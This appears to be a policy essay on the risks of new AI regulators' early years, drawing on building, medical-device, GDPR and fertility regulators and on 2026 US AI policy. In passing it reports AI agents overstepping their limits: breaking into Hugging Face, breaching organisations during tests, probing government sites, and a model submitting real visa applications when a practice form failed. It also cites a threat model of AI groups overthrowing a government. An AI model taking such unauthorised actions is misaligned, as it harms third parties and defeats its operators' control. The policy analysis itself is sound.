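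Preparation time alone does not seem to be enough. The Building Safety Regulator had more than a year between its Act and its first building approvals, and it consulted an "early adopters" group of companies. But its earlier experience was in advising on planning applications, a different job from approving construction. The HFEA, by contrast, inherited people who had done almost exactly the job it was about to do.

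The voluntary body could not have revealed the flaw in section 33, because the section did not yet exist. The body had no criminal law to apply, so its doctors could talk to one another under ordinary rules of confidentiality. A voluntary predecessor can test forms, visits and technical standards, but not the legal powers and penalties that only its successor will have. If a government built a statutory AI regulator around the UK AI Security Institute or CAISI, its staff would likewise have experience of testing models with developers' consent, but not of giving orders to unwilling developers.

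Continuity may also have a drawback. A parliamentary motion with 31 signatures (Alton, 1994) complained that some HFEA inspectors worked for hospitals with a financial interest in fertility treatment. Its sponsors objected to embryo research itself, and *Human Fertilisation And Embryology Authority* (Thurnham, 1994), a rival motion, praised the HFEA as a model for other countries. Even so, a regulator that takes over a profession's own licensing scheme may overlook the same problems the profession did.

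### What recurs

| Regime | What was new | Delay or harm | Time to correction | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building Safety Regulator | Body, law and powers | Complaints of waits over nine months, against limits of 8 and 12 weeks | Still above the limits after almost three years | Borrowed teams and too few specialists, made worse by newness |
| Medical Device Regulation | Law; many certifiers were old | 43% of applications certified by February 2025 | Deadlines now run to 2027 and 2028 | Deadlines set before capacity existed |
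| GDPR | Law and cooperation system; most authorities were old | Slow cross-border cases | Almost nine years until the procedural law applies | Cases concentrated without a common procedure |
| HFEA | Body and law, with a voluntary predecessor | Doctors barred from sharing vital information | Under 12 months from the start of licensing | Drafting error |

In all three slow regimes, whoever set the timetable did not control some of the people needed to meet it. The Building Safety Regulator waited for councils and fire services to release experts, the EU waited for notified bodies to qualify, and complainants in one country waited for an authority in another. The HFEA, by contrast, inspected and decided for itself. An AI regulator that relies on outside auditors or a few testing laboratories would have the same weakness as the slow regimes.

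The regulated companies were also new to the process. Incomplete applications caused problems in both building and medical device regulation, and some of the early delay ended once applicants learned what to submit. A regulator's staff can only partly control this risk, but publishing a few examples of successful applications would probably help more than another month of internal training.

How quickly a flaw was fixed had little to do with how serious it was. The HFEA's problem was dangerous but needed only a short amendment that all the main parties supported. The GDPR's problem required agreement between the European Parliament and 27 governments, and BSR needed staff who take years to train. A design flaw can therefore become visible in the first months and still do harm for a decade.

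These cases support the claim about latent design flaws more than the claim about shared norms. Developers did complain that different building teams reached inconsistent decisions, as one would expect from strangers with different habits, and the regulator asked the industry for specific examples. But the main failure in the three troubled regimes was slowness, not misuse of power. None of the four regimes was simply abolished, so closure statistics would miss almost everything that went wrong.

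### Why four cases cannot give a failure rate

Regulators that run into trouble are better documented than those that succeed. The House of Lords held an inquiry into the Building Safety Regulator because people were complaining, and a regulator that meets its deadlines is less likely to prompt one. Suppose governments create 40 regulators, and 10 have serious early trouble. If official inquiries cover 8 of those 10 but only 2 of the other 30, a researcher who reads the inquiries will find trouble in 80% of cases, even though only 25% of all the regulators had it.

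The records also measure delays better than safety benefits, because a developer can count the weeks a building site stood empty, but nobody knows how many people would have died if an official had not rejected a faulty smoke system. If the Building Safety Regulator's strictness prevented even one major fire, some of its slowness was justified. The statutory time limits are also an imperfect standard, since Parliament set them before anyone had tried the new procedure. Missing them shows that the plan was unrealistic, but only sometimes that the regulator worked badly.

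Many of the witnesses had something to gain. The Building Safety Regulator stressed poor applications, developers stressed slow officials, and notified bodies have reason to emphasise the time files spend with manufacturers. The witnesses agree on the main delays but not on how much each party was to blame.

A better study would list every regulator that a government created in a given period before looking at how any of them performed. It would then compare their decision times and serious errors with those of older regulators that received a new duty of similar size in the same years. If both groups struggled equally, the problem would be the new duty and not the new organisation. The medical device and GDPR cases, in which experienced bodies struggled with new laws, are a reason to take that possibility seriously.

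## Is the early-period risk greater for AI than in other fields?

A new AI regulator's mistakes could do more harm than those of most new regulators, but they may not be more frequent. Rapid change and developers' secrecy make AI hard for any regulator to oversee, whether new or established. Other features that seem special to AI, such as the small number of developers, also exist in older fields and sometimes make a regulator's job easier.

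### How much AI changes while a regulator learns

If some measure of AI ability doubles every $d$ months, then over $m$ months it grows by a factor of

$$2^{m/d}$$

Suppose the doubling time is four months and a new regulator takes 24 months to settle in. That is enough time for six doublings, a 64-fold increase. If the regulator takes 36 months, the increase is 512-fold. Three years is plausible, since England's Building Safety Regulator was still missing its time limits after almost that long.

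The four-month figure comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. METR has a set of more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and for most of them it has paid skilled people to do the work and timed them. It gives each model six attempts at every task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, at which METR expects the model to succeed half the time.

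*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. Faisal (2026), citing The Information in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, puts the new doubling time at about 3.6 months and says the best models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. At that rate, the length of tasks that models can finish would grow 100-fold in 24 months.

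Progress may also be speeding up. After an 11-week investigation at Anthropic, METR estimated that the company's benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). If that continued, a regulator's first two years would cover almost four years of progress at the old pace. But METR warned that the benchmarks might overstate real improvement because they cover tasks that are easy to check. It also said the earlier pace might have been unusually slow (Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026)).

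### How reliable are the measurements?

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's margin of error for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, ran from 5 to 66 hours. The top of that range is 13 times the bottom, a gap of nearly four doublings, or about 15 months of progress. METR warned on its tracker that values above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. Older estimates look more reliable, since most results stayed within the earlier margins of error when METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models with a larger set of tasks in January.

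Critics also doubt that the tasks resemble real work. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin calls them contrived and says METR relied on a very small, biased sample of people. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that reliability can't be judged from a 50% success rate. METR accepts some of this criticism, describing its tasks as cleaner than most paid work and comparing a model's time horizon to what a new employee with no background knowledge could do.

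Figures from inside the companies are much lower than estimates based on METR's chart. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that models succeed 80% of the time on real tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure upwards to allow for unclear instructions and faulty tools. The METR-based estimates are 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. But company data also show fast improvement. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that agents' success rate on the company's own two-to-four-hour research tasks rose from 23% in March to 46% in October 2026.

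The improvement is also uneven. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Even a perfect measure of task length would not measure risk, which also depends on a model's safeguards, who can use it and what they want to do with it. A model that can do 64-hour tasks is not 64 times as dangerous as one that can do one-hour tasks. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 had the same underlying ability, but Anthropic considered only Fable 5, which had stronger safeguards, safe enough for the public.

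### Does fast change make the first years worse?

A regulator should care more about how quickly its knowledge goes out of date than about the 64-fold figure. Officials who learn how to run a fair appeal can use that knowledge for decades, but a test for dangerous abilities may be useless a year later.

Suppose officials learn 10 useful lessons a year, and a share $s$ of what they already know becomes useless each year. After $n$ years, the number of lessons that are still useful is

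$$\frac{10\,(1-(1-s)^n)}{s}$$

| Years of experience | Slow-changing field (10% lost a year) | Fast-changing field (50% lost a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 41 | 19 |
| 10 | 65 | 20 |
| Long-run limit | 100 | 20 |

Now suppose that both regulators start with a 12% yearly chance of serious failure, and that each useful lesson lowers it by 0.1 percentage points. The regulator in the slow-changing field eventually gets down to 2%, while the one in the fast-changing field never gets below 10%. The early-period risk is therefore 10 points in the slow field and 2 points in the fast one. Fast change leaves the second regulator with a higher chance of failure overall, but that chance is only slightly higher in its first years than in its later ones.

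The numbers are invented, but they illustrate that the speed of AI development is a better argument that oversight will always be difficult than that the early years are especially dangerous. The argument also applies less to shared norms than to technical knowledge, because a norm against using safety powers to punish a company's political speech does not go out of date when a new model comes out.

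### Few developers and few comparable cases

Drug regulators can learn from thousands of patients who took the same molecule, but AI models vary, and developers and users keep modifying them, so it is hard to know whether a finding about one model applies to the next. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, consider this one of the biggest differences between regulating AI and the work of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

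A standard calculation shows how much the number of cases matters. If a regulator has seen $n$ comparable cases without a certain harm, it can rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates of harm above

$$1-0.05^{1/n}$$

If a trial of 3,000 patients produces no serious reactions, a drug regulator can be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%. After 20 model releases without a disaster, an AI regulator can only be equally confident that the rate is below 14%. The lack of data is less of a problem for common harms such as fraud, because a single model can have hundreds of millions of users. It is most serious for rare, severe harms, which are also hard to study in nuclear power.

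Carpenter and Ezell add that it may be impossible to assign probabilities to AI's risks, and that some harms are hard even to imagine. Drug regulators, by contrast, usually know what to look for, such as liver damage, and how to measure it.

But they did not start with that knowledge. The first general US drug law, in 1906, let officials inspect drugs and remove them from the market, but not approve them beforehand. Review before sale came in the 1930s, and companies had to prove that drugs worked only after 1962. Carpenter and Ezell say the system took most of a century to develop. Even then it had gaps. Companies promised 85 follow-up studies for drugs approved in 2008, but had completed only 26 of them five years later. Uncertainty is therefore normal for a new regulator, although an AI regulator is unlikely to have decades to reduce it.

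A small number of developers also makes supervision easier. An AI regulator with 50 technical staff could assign ten to each of five developers, while Europe's certifiers of medical devices had more than 28,000 applications. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that approving products before sale may work best in an industry with few firms. They also note that training a frontier model takes so much computing power that data-centre operators could notice an undeclared project.

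The advantage of having few parties to supervise may not last if smaller groups can modify published models. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024), by a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), compares such groups to pirate radio stations, which the FCC had to track down one by one. The number of parties is therefore small only for the most advanced models.

### Mistakes that nobody can undo

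Many regulators have learned from disasters. England, for example, changed its building control system after the Grenfell Tower fire. Carpenter and Ezell favour gradual learning but concede that it has a weakness in AI, because the most severe harms could create conditions that are hard to escape.

Deaths are irreversible in every field, but AI adds a further risk because models are easy to copy. A regulator can order a bad drug off pharmacy shelves, but nobody can recall every copy of an AI model once its developer has published its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Even an unreleased model could be copied and used by a thief, whereas a drug that fails its trials does little harm in a company's storeroom.

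Irreversibility makes a failure more costly without making it more likely. Suppose being new adds five percentage points to a regulator's yearly chance of serious failure. If a failure costs £100 million, the expected cost of being new is £5 million a year. If it costs £10 billion, the same added risk has an expected cost of £500 million a year.

Some failures are also worse than others because they can't be reversed. An unjustified suspension can do real damage, but officials can lift it, as the US Commerce Department did after 18 days with its order against Anthropic. If officials fail to stop the release of a dangerous model's weights, they may be unable to recall them. This is a reason to worry more about non-use than misuse when the possible harm is severe, though misuse still matters because a government that learns to punish its critics through safety orders may not stop willingly.

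### Knowledge inside the companies

Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, points out that a regulator can buy a car or a medical device, take it apart and test it. Patents also force companies to explain how many inventions work. But developers of the most advanced AI models keep their methods secret, and outside researchers cannot reproduce the largest models. Hadfield concludes that the only people who might know the answers to some questions about risk have promised their employers not to reveal them.

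Also, most people with the right skills work for companies. According to an essay on AI governance in Just Security, about 70% of new PhDs in AI go into industry, compared with 20% two decades earlier.

METR's investigation of Anthropic shows how much an outsider can learn with a developer's help. Anthropic gave METR data on its training runs and unreleased models, and let it interview staff. But Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the published report, and Infobae reports that it removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers move faster. The blogger thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone do not clearly show the acceleration METR found. A regulator that examined only products on the market could have missed it.

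Outsiders can still find mistakes when they have enough information. In May, METR (2026) reviewed a risk report by Anthropic and judged that the evidence did not adequately support the report's conclusion, partly because of weaknesses in a staff survey. The gap in knowledge also depends partly on what the law requires companies to disclose. US law requires each bank to give supervisors hundreds or thousands of figures every quarter. Hadfield proposes a confidential register of frontier models for a similar purpose.

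The AI agent incidents of 2026 tested oversight before most governments had such access. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, disclosed a break-in on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during tests dating back to April, and in September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had probed US government websites. In all these cases, the public learned of the developer's role from the developer. In Europe, it was unclear whether the AI Act even covered such tests. Much of the response was also voluntary. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for an industry-wide slowdown, which OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported and President Trump opposed.

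### A new body or an existing agency?

Governments could avoid some early-period risk by giving AI oversight to agencies that already have experienced staff and shared norms. Lina Khan made the legal case for this when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, saying that "there is no AI exemption to the laws on the books". Fraud, for example, is illegal whether or not the fraudster uses AI. The essay in Just Security likewise argues that most laws can govern most uses of AI most of the time.

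Oversight by existing agencies works best for particular uses of AI. A medical regulator can assess an AI tool that reads X-rays because it knows how much harm a missed tumour can do and how to test for missed tumours. But the model underlying the tool may also write software, give legal advice and control other programs, so no existing agency is an obvious choice to oversee it. Hadfield compares such models to electricity, which governments regulate directly as well as through rules for appliances.

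The former FCC chairman wants a new agency because, in his experience, laws and structures from the industrial age often don't fit digital technology. His account of the FCC also shows a drawback of experienced agencies. Broadcasting licences were meant to serve the public, but under industry pressure they came to protect the companies that held them. Established agencies also apply old rules, as the Commerce Department's order against Anthropic showed.

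The best division is probably for existing agencies to regulate uses of AI and for a specialised body to regulate frontier models. That body would have less to learn if it covered only models, and it could borrow lawyers and procedures from an older agency. It would still be new to its main job, and it and the existing agencies would need a rule for cases where a faulty model causes a faulty product.

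### Should governments start early or wait?

About half a century ago, David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. Early in a technology's life, controlling it is easy, but nobody knows enough about the harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are clear, control is slow and expensive. According to the essay in Just Security, Collingridge thought keeping decisions flexible or reversible was more promising than trying to predict the harms. The essay warns that even this can come too late.

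In *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, Leicht (2024) argues for delaying binding rules. He says that supporters of AI safety lost credibility by warning of dangers that had not yet appeared, and that early rules impose immediate burdens but bring benefits only later, which helps opponents organise. Leicht accepts that his argument is weaker if severe risks arrive suddenly, without smaller incidents first. The agent incidents of 2026 were smaller warnings of this kind, but the next danger may come without one.

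Delaying a new AI regulator reduces early-period risk only if the government uses the time to write better rules or train staff. A new regulator makes mistakes whenever it opens. If a government waits two years, the regulator will make its first mistakes at a time when models may be able to do tasks 64 times as long as they can now and many more businesses may depend on them.

The choice can be put as a rough comparison. Let $M$ be the extra cost of the mistakes a government would make by acting now, $L$ the loss from a serious harm, and $p$ the increase in the chance of that harm if the government waits. Acting now is better if

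$$pL > M$$

If the harm would be 200 times as great as the damage from early mistakes, acting now is worthwhile when waiting raises the chance of harm by more than half a percentage point. Nobody has reliable figures for $p$ or $L$, and a large enough imagined disaster could justify almost any rule. Carpenter and Ezell warn that a horrifying scenario does not by itself justify the strictest response. Making early orders easy to reverse lowers $M$, which strengthens the case for acting early without requiring anyone to predict a catastrophe.

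### What is distinctive about AI

AI stands out most because its abilities can change greatly before a new regulator has finished recruiting. Medicines and buildings change too, but a drug keeps the same formula after approval, and most buildings stand for decades. AI is also unusual because outsiders cannot buy the most advanced product and take it apart, and because anyone who obtains a model's weights can make unlimited copies.

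Uncertainty, a shortage of specialists and a small number of powerful companies are familiar regulatory problems that are more severe in AI. Drug regulators began with little science, and the Building Safety Regulator competed for scarce engineers. None of these problems shows that AI oversight will fail unusually often in its first years, but they do make it risky to assume that an AI regulator that survives those years will then be as dependable as a mature regulator in a slower-moving field.

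## Should governments build capacity before using strong powers?

Under the capacity-first approach, governments hire staff, build expertise and secure access to information before they grant or use strong powers. A new regulator will make mistakes, and this approach lets officials make their first ones in requests for documents, where errors do little damage. This is a good way to train officials, provided that companies have a legal duty to hand over information. But the strong powers remain untested, and a crisis may come before the training is over.

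### Radical optionality

The fullest statement of the approach comes from two legal scholars at the Institute for Law & AI. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, advise governments to avoid heavy rules for now and to prepare to regulate well if the need becomes clear. They make four assumptions:

1. Within ten years, AI could bring about a change at least as large as the Industrial Revolution.
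2. Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, what harm they may cause or how best to govern them.
3. A technology this important to national security will need some government oversight.
4. Governments need years to build the capacity for that oversight.

The case for building capacity early depends mainly on the claim that capacity takes a long time to build. If a government could hire a hundred specialists within a month of noticing a danger, it would lose little by waiting to hire them. England's Building Safety Regulator spent years short of inspectors and engineers, which suggests that governments cannot count on hiring that quickly.

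The word "radical" refers to how much the two scholars would spend. They argue that a measure with a 95% chance of achieving nothing would still be worth its cost "a thousand times over" because of the other 5%. If the measure costs $C$ and brings a benefit $B$ when it works, this means

$$0.05\,B = 1000\,C, \quad\text{so}\quad B = 20{,}000\,C$$

A $1 billion hiring programme with a 1 in 20,000 chance of success would break even only if success brought $20 trillion of benefits. A second Industrial Revolution could involve sums that large, but one hiring programme would have only a small effect on how it went. The argument doesn't need benefits that large, because a measure with a 5% chance of success breaks even if success would bring benefits worth 20 times its cost.

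### What governments would build

Winter and Bullock's first priority is for companies to publish some facts about their models and report more sensitive ones to a government office in confidence. Under President Biden, the US Commerce Department proposed such a reporting rule, covering safety test results and the protection of model weights. Winter and Bullock estimate that about five companies would each have had to send one email every few months. The companies asked for changes to the details but did not oppose the idea. The department abandoned the rule after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it.

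If each of the five companies had reported every three months, officials would have received 20 reports a year, enough to learn what a good report contains and which follow-up questions get useful answers.

Companies' employees are another source of information. California's law protects only frontier AI staff whose job is to deal with catastrophic risks. Winter and Bullock want a federal law that also covers warnings about dangers that break no law. Their example is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities. Releasing such a model without warning would probably have been legal.

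They also want governments to test models themselves, for both the results and the practice. In the United States, this would begin with a statute and more money for CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body. Governments should hire more specialists than they currently need and keep a "reserve corps" of private-sector experts to call on in an emergency. Once reporting works, auditors should check whether companies' safety policies are adequate and whether the companies follow them.

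The last part of the plan is flexible legal authority. Winter and Bullock would let an agency define which models a law covers, because an agency can update a definition faster than a legislature can. They cite SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, which would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months after the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model that the bill would not have covered, because the final training run for its base model had apparently cost less than $6 million.

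Legislators probably added the $100 million threshold to reassure small companies that the law would never reach them. An agency that can change who the law covers at any time cannot give that assurance. The scholars accept this drawback of flexibility but want narrow delegation and close oversight by elected politicians.

### Why not regulate heavily now?

Winter and Bullock argue that governments are bad at predicting technology and slow to correct their mistakes. In 1992 the US Congress passed a law on home audio recording, and personal computers made most of it obsolete almost immediately. They think the government's hands-off approach to the early internet has proved better over time. They also doubt that strict rules in democracies would make a global catastrophe less likely, since authoritarian states would continue their own research.

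Two examples prove little, and the internet is a mixed example because the security gaps that Bommasani and colleagues describe also date from its early years. Evidence from other regulators gives more support to the point about slow correction. Legislators needed almost nine years to give Europe's privacy authorities a common procedure. But slow correction affects new agencies as well as new rules, so a government that builds the wrong kind of capacity may also be stuck with it.

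In an interview with the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein, Winter and Bullock criticised Europe's approach because it risked creating rules without the expertise to enforce them, according to the summary of *Scaling Laws, Radical Optionality* (Rozenshtein, Winter and Bullock, 2026). The EU had a similar problem with its medical device rules, when deadlines arrived before enough certifiers were ready. But a regulator with strong powers can start by using only its milder ones, as the EU's AI Office did.

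Winter and Bullock also reject leaving AI to the market. They point out that no sensible government would let private citizens buy nuclear weapons, and that AI may become as important to armed forces as nuclear fission. They warn that an unprepared government may then regulate in a panic, with rules that hurt companies without protecting anyone. They wrote this in April 2026, and the June order against Anthropic looks like a small example of what they feared.

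### Principles before rules, or publication before law

In *From Principles to Rules* (2024), Jonas Schuett and co-authors propose a different order, in which governments start with broad legal principles, watch closely how developers comply, and move towards detailed rules as safety practice matures. A principle might require developers to protect their models from theft, while a rule would list the locks, passwords and checks they must use. Rules are easier to enforce, but they go out of date and encourage companies to follow their wording rather than their purpose.

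This approach makes developers legally responsible from the start, which Winter and Bullock mostly avoid. It is also demanding for a new regulator, because broad principles give officials the most discretion when they have the fewest shared norms. One official may accept a company's security plan that a colleague would reject. Schuett et al. recognise that principles take a lot of resources to supervise and want governments to build capacity urgently.

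Rosenbacke and colleagues propose starting with a single company. It would publish who can stop its systems, record its main decisions, and report how long it takes to build a model and how long it takes to check one. It could do this within a week, without waiting for competitors or governments and without revealing what its models can do. Next, a contract would give an outsider the power to stop a system. Finally, a law would make the arrangement permanent.

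They support this order with a review of fifty older safeguards, from football referees to stock-exchange trading halts, and report that almost all began as a single rule that one party adopted alone. Bank supervision, for example, started as an agreement among banks before it became law. But a list of well-known safeguards mostly contains successes. If a hundred companies published similar promises and 95 led nowhere, people would remember the five that became laws.

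| Proposal | First step | Later step | Binding at the start? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter and Bullock | Reporting, testing and hiring | Stronger rules if the need becomes clear | Mainly the duty to give information |
| Schuett and co-authors | Broad principles under close supervision | Detailed rules | Yes |
| Rosenbacke and colleagues | Publication by one company | A contract, then a law | No |

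### The White House accord and the Super Intelligence Force

US policy in autumn 2026 began much as Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest, with voluntary promises by companies. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight on 29 September. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the policy of working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

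The Czech news site iDNES, in *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*, lists four promises the companies made in the accord: to monitor their models' abilities through internal controls, create teams to run those controls, work with independent outside auditors, and set up an independent committee to oversee the teams. Kanchwala points out in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* that the accord creates no legal duties. The White House was considering binding regulation along the same lines, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

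The companies agreed to more precise dates on 3 December, when they met members of the Super Intelligence Force, Trump's AI task force. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that each company will hire an auditor and form an internal team by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by the same date.

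Because the companies hire the auditors, the audits would fail one of Rosenbacke and colleagues' tests for independence, which is that the company under review should not pay the person who checks it. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. Her firm sells accredited AI audits, so she has a commercial interest in the answer, but a weak auditor could still give the public false confidence.

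The Force has not announced any power of its own to fine a company or stop a model. Its chairman, Jay Clayton, said that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) or the Justice Department would deal with any wrongdoing, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. Those agencies enforce existing laws, so they probably wouldn't act against a company just for missing an accord deadline, but a company that advertised an audit it had never had might face a case for deceiving the public.

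The Force first met on 15 October. It set up committees on incident reporting, critical infrastructure and law enforcement, and ordered a risk study. It must report to Trump within 120 days on matters including standards for advanced models and the possible costs of excessive regulation. That deadline is 1 February 2027 if counted from the announcement, or 12 February if counted from the first meeting. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the Force's reported charter includes the question of whether companies should have a legal duty to report security breaches.

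*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an incident that tested the new arrangements before that meeting. An Anthropic model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August. Anthropic itself reported this to the government, and it disclosed the incident publicly in October.

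The Force responded that developers must disclose such incidents immediately and repair any harm. It warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Yet MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* reports that on 17 October Clayton was still describing mandatory reporting as something the Force was considering. Officials had stated an expectation, not created a new federal duty. Such expectations can become shared norms, but a company that ignores one may face nothing worse than criticism.

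Three federal agencies, NIST, NSA and CISA, gave companies more detail on 16 October in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). The document lists ten voluntary practices, including monitoring AI agents for unexpected activity, shutting it down, verifying containment before a restart and notifying the government. It defines a "control incident" as an AI agent taking significant actions that nobody instructed and that break its operator's limits. Officials and companies now at least have a common definition to debate. CAISI helped write the document under a new name, CAISSI, its third name since 2023.

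The Justice Department announced its own AI task force on 5 November. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) explains that the task force will coordinate investigations and recommend priorities. The task force can ask prosecutors to notify it when they want to open an AI case and before they bring charges. This could help prosecutors develop common habits more quickly, but it also gives a few political appointees an early view of every case they ask about.

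| Arrangement | What it can require | Done by early December 2026 | Next date |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Nothing by law | Six companies signed and agreed deadlines | 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 |
| Super Intelligence Force | Nothing by itself | Committees, risk study, work on incident reporting | Report due 1 or 12 February 2027 |
| Key practices | Nothing by law | Ten practices published | None |
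| Justice Department task force | Notice from prosecutors, on request | Formed to coordinate use of existing laws | None |

The accord's teams, auditors and committees build capacity inside and around the companies, while Winter and Bullock's capacity-first approach would build it inside the government, with a statute and a budget. Hindustan Times reported a related criticism from the Democratic congresswoman Lori Trahan, who said that the Force lacked a lasting strategy with authority from Congress.

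The timetable is also awkward because Clayton's team will have to recommend what should follow the accord with almost no experience of how it works. The companies' internal standards are due one day before the earlier date for the Force's report and 12 days before the later one.

### Can officials learn anything without strong powers?

A company with a minor problem may report it to look responsible, while one with a serious problem has more reason to keep quiet. Officials who rely on voluntary reports could therefore receive many and still miss the worst cases. Winter and Bullock partly avoid this objection because they want a legal duty to report. They oppose early use of powers over what companies may build, but not of powers to find out what companies are doing.

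But a duty to report can fail too. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* examines the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Californian officials said the incident did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI did notify the EU, but EU rules do not require an independent investigation. A regulator therefore needs a well-drafted threshold and the right to investigate, which is already a fairly strong power.

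Skilled people may also leave a body that can only write reports. Winter and Bullock do not answer this objection directly, but they attribute recruitment problems to low pay, slow hiring and a lack of urgency. The UK's AI Security Institute, which they call world-leading, has no direct regulatory powers either, so money and interesting work may partly make up for the lack of powers. They put its funding at roughly ten times CAISI's, well above Transformer's estimate. A fair test would compare resignations at bodies with similar pay but different powers.

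The opposite worry is that capable officials will look for reasons to use their capacity. Winter and Bullock refuse to recommend wider emergency powers because a government could use them to punish its enemies. They cite the US military's dispute with Anthropic as an example. They argue that testing models and reading reports are much harder to abuse, and that Congress and the White House should supervise the officials who do this work.

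White House supervision offers little protection when the White House gives the improper order. A reader commenting on a shorter version of Bullock's (2026) argument noted that the Supreme Court had just ended the FTC's independence from the president, and thought this would make it hard to build an expert staff. Courts and Congress are better safeguards against such orders, but they act more slowly.

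### What if a crisis comes first?

Suppose a government needs $T$ years to build capacity, and each year brings a chance $q$ of a crisis that calls for strong powers. The chance that the crisis comes before the government is ready is

$$1-(1-q)^T$$

If the event that governments are preparing for has a 10% chance of happening each year, the chance that it happens during three years of preparation is 27%. At 20% a year, the chance is 49%. If capacity takes years to build, that is a reason to start now, but also to doubt that it will be ready in time.

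Paul Christiano, who was head of safety at CAISI until 2026 and still advises it, thinks the yearly risk from AI is high. The introduction to *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026) summarises his view that an out-of-control group of AI models could try to overthrow a government as early as next year. He thinks developers should probably slow down now, until they and governments have the security and risk management needed to stop later when it matters. This reverses the order of the capacity-first approach, since restraint comes first and provides time to build capacity.

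Winter and Bullock accept that preparation may stop being enough. They say that if severe dangers are already appearing, substantial regulation could be necessary and politically inevitable, and a prepared government will regulate better than an unprepared one. Even a half-prepared government will do better than an unprepared one. But they do not specify what evidence should trigger the change from preparing to regulating. Without an agreed trigger, those who want to wait can keep asking for another year of data.

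Delay obviously appeals to companies. The scholars say that their measures would put a negligible burden on developers, and that some leading companies have asked for compulsory audits. A sceptic could reply that companies welcome measures that demand little of them. Bullock argues that preparation also serves the public, and that companies may themselves prefer a competent regulator if a surge of public anger makes regulation unavoidable. The essay also argues that people who want stricter rules should support building capacity in the meantime, because a treaty to ban frontier AI has no realistic chance of becoming law soon.

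But waiting can make strong rules politically harder to impose later, even though the government keeps its legal options open. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate by The Information that Anthropic alone signed agreements for computing power worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. Companies and investors with commitments of that size will fight harder against a rule that leaves the equipment idle.

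### What capacity leaves untested

Of the early-period risks, this approach most clearly reduces a lack of skill. Officials who have read 20 safety reports and tested ten models will make fewer technical mistakes when they assess a dangerous one. Shared norms should also improve, because routine work teaches officials how much information to request, who may see it and when colleagues will object. A team used to guarding trade secrets would probably notice if a minister asked for them without a safety reason.

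Those norms cover only the work that officials have done, so staff who have never considered a suspension may still disagree about how much evidence it needs. The norms also need a lasting institution. Members of the Super Intelligence Force come from intelligence, defence, consumer protection and personnel management. If the Force closes after 120 days, any habits they have formed will continue only in the agencies they return to.

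Building capacity helps much less with hidden design flaws in strong powers, because regulators do not test a suspension order by reading reports. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority had an experienced voluntary predecessor, but the new law it operated under still contained a dangerous mistake.

*Radical Optionality* does not include a suspension power among its concrete measures. Leaving it out protects companies from misuse of the power, but in an emergency officials would have to use laws written for other purposes, as they did in June 2026. Legislators could partly address this by drafting a limited suspension power while the regulator is still hiring, so that its staff can rehearse with the actual text before anyone has the authority to sign an order.

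## Does phasing in duties and powers help?

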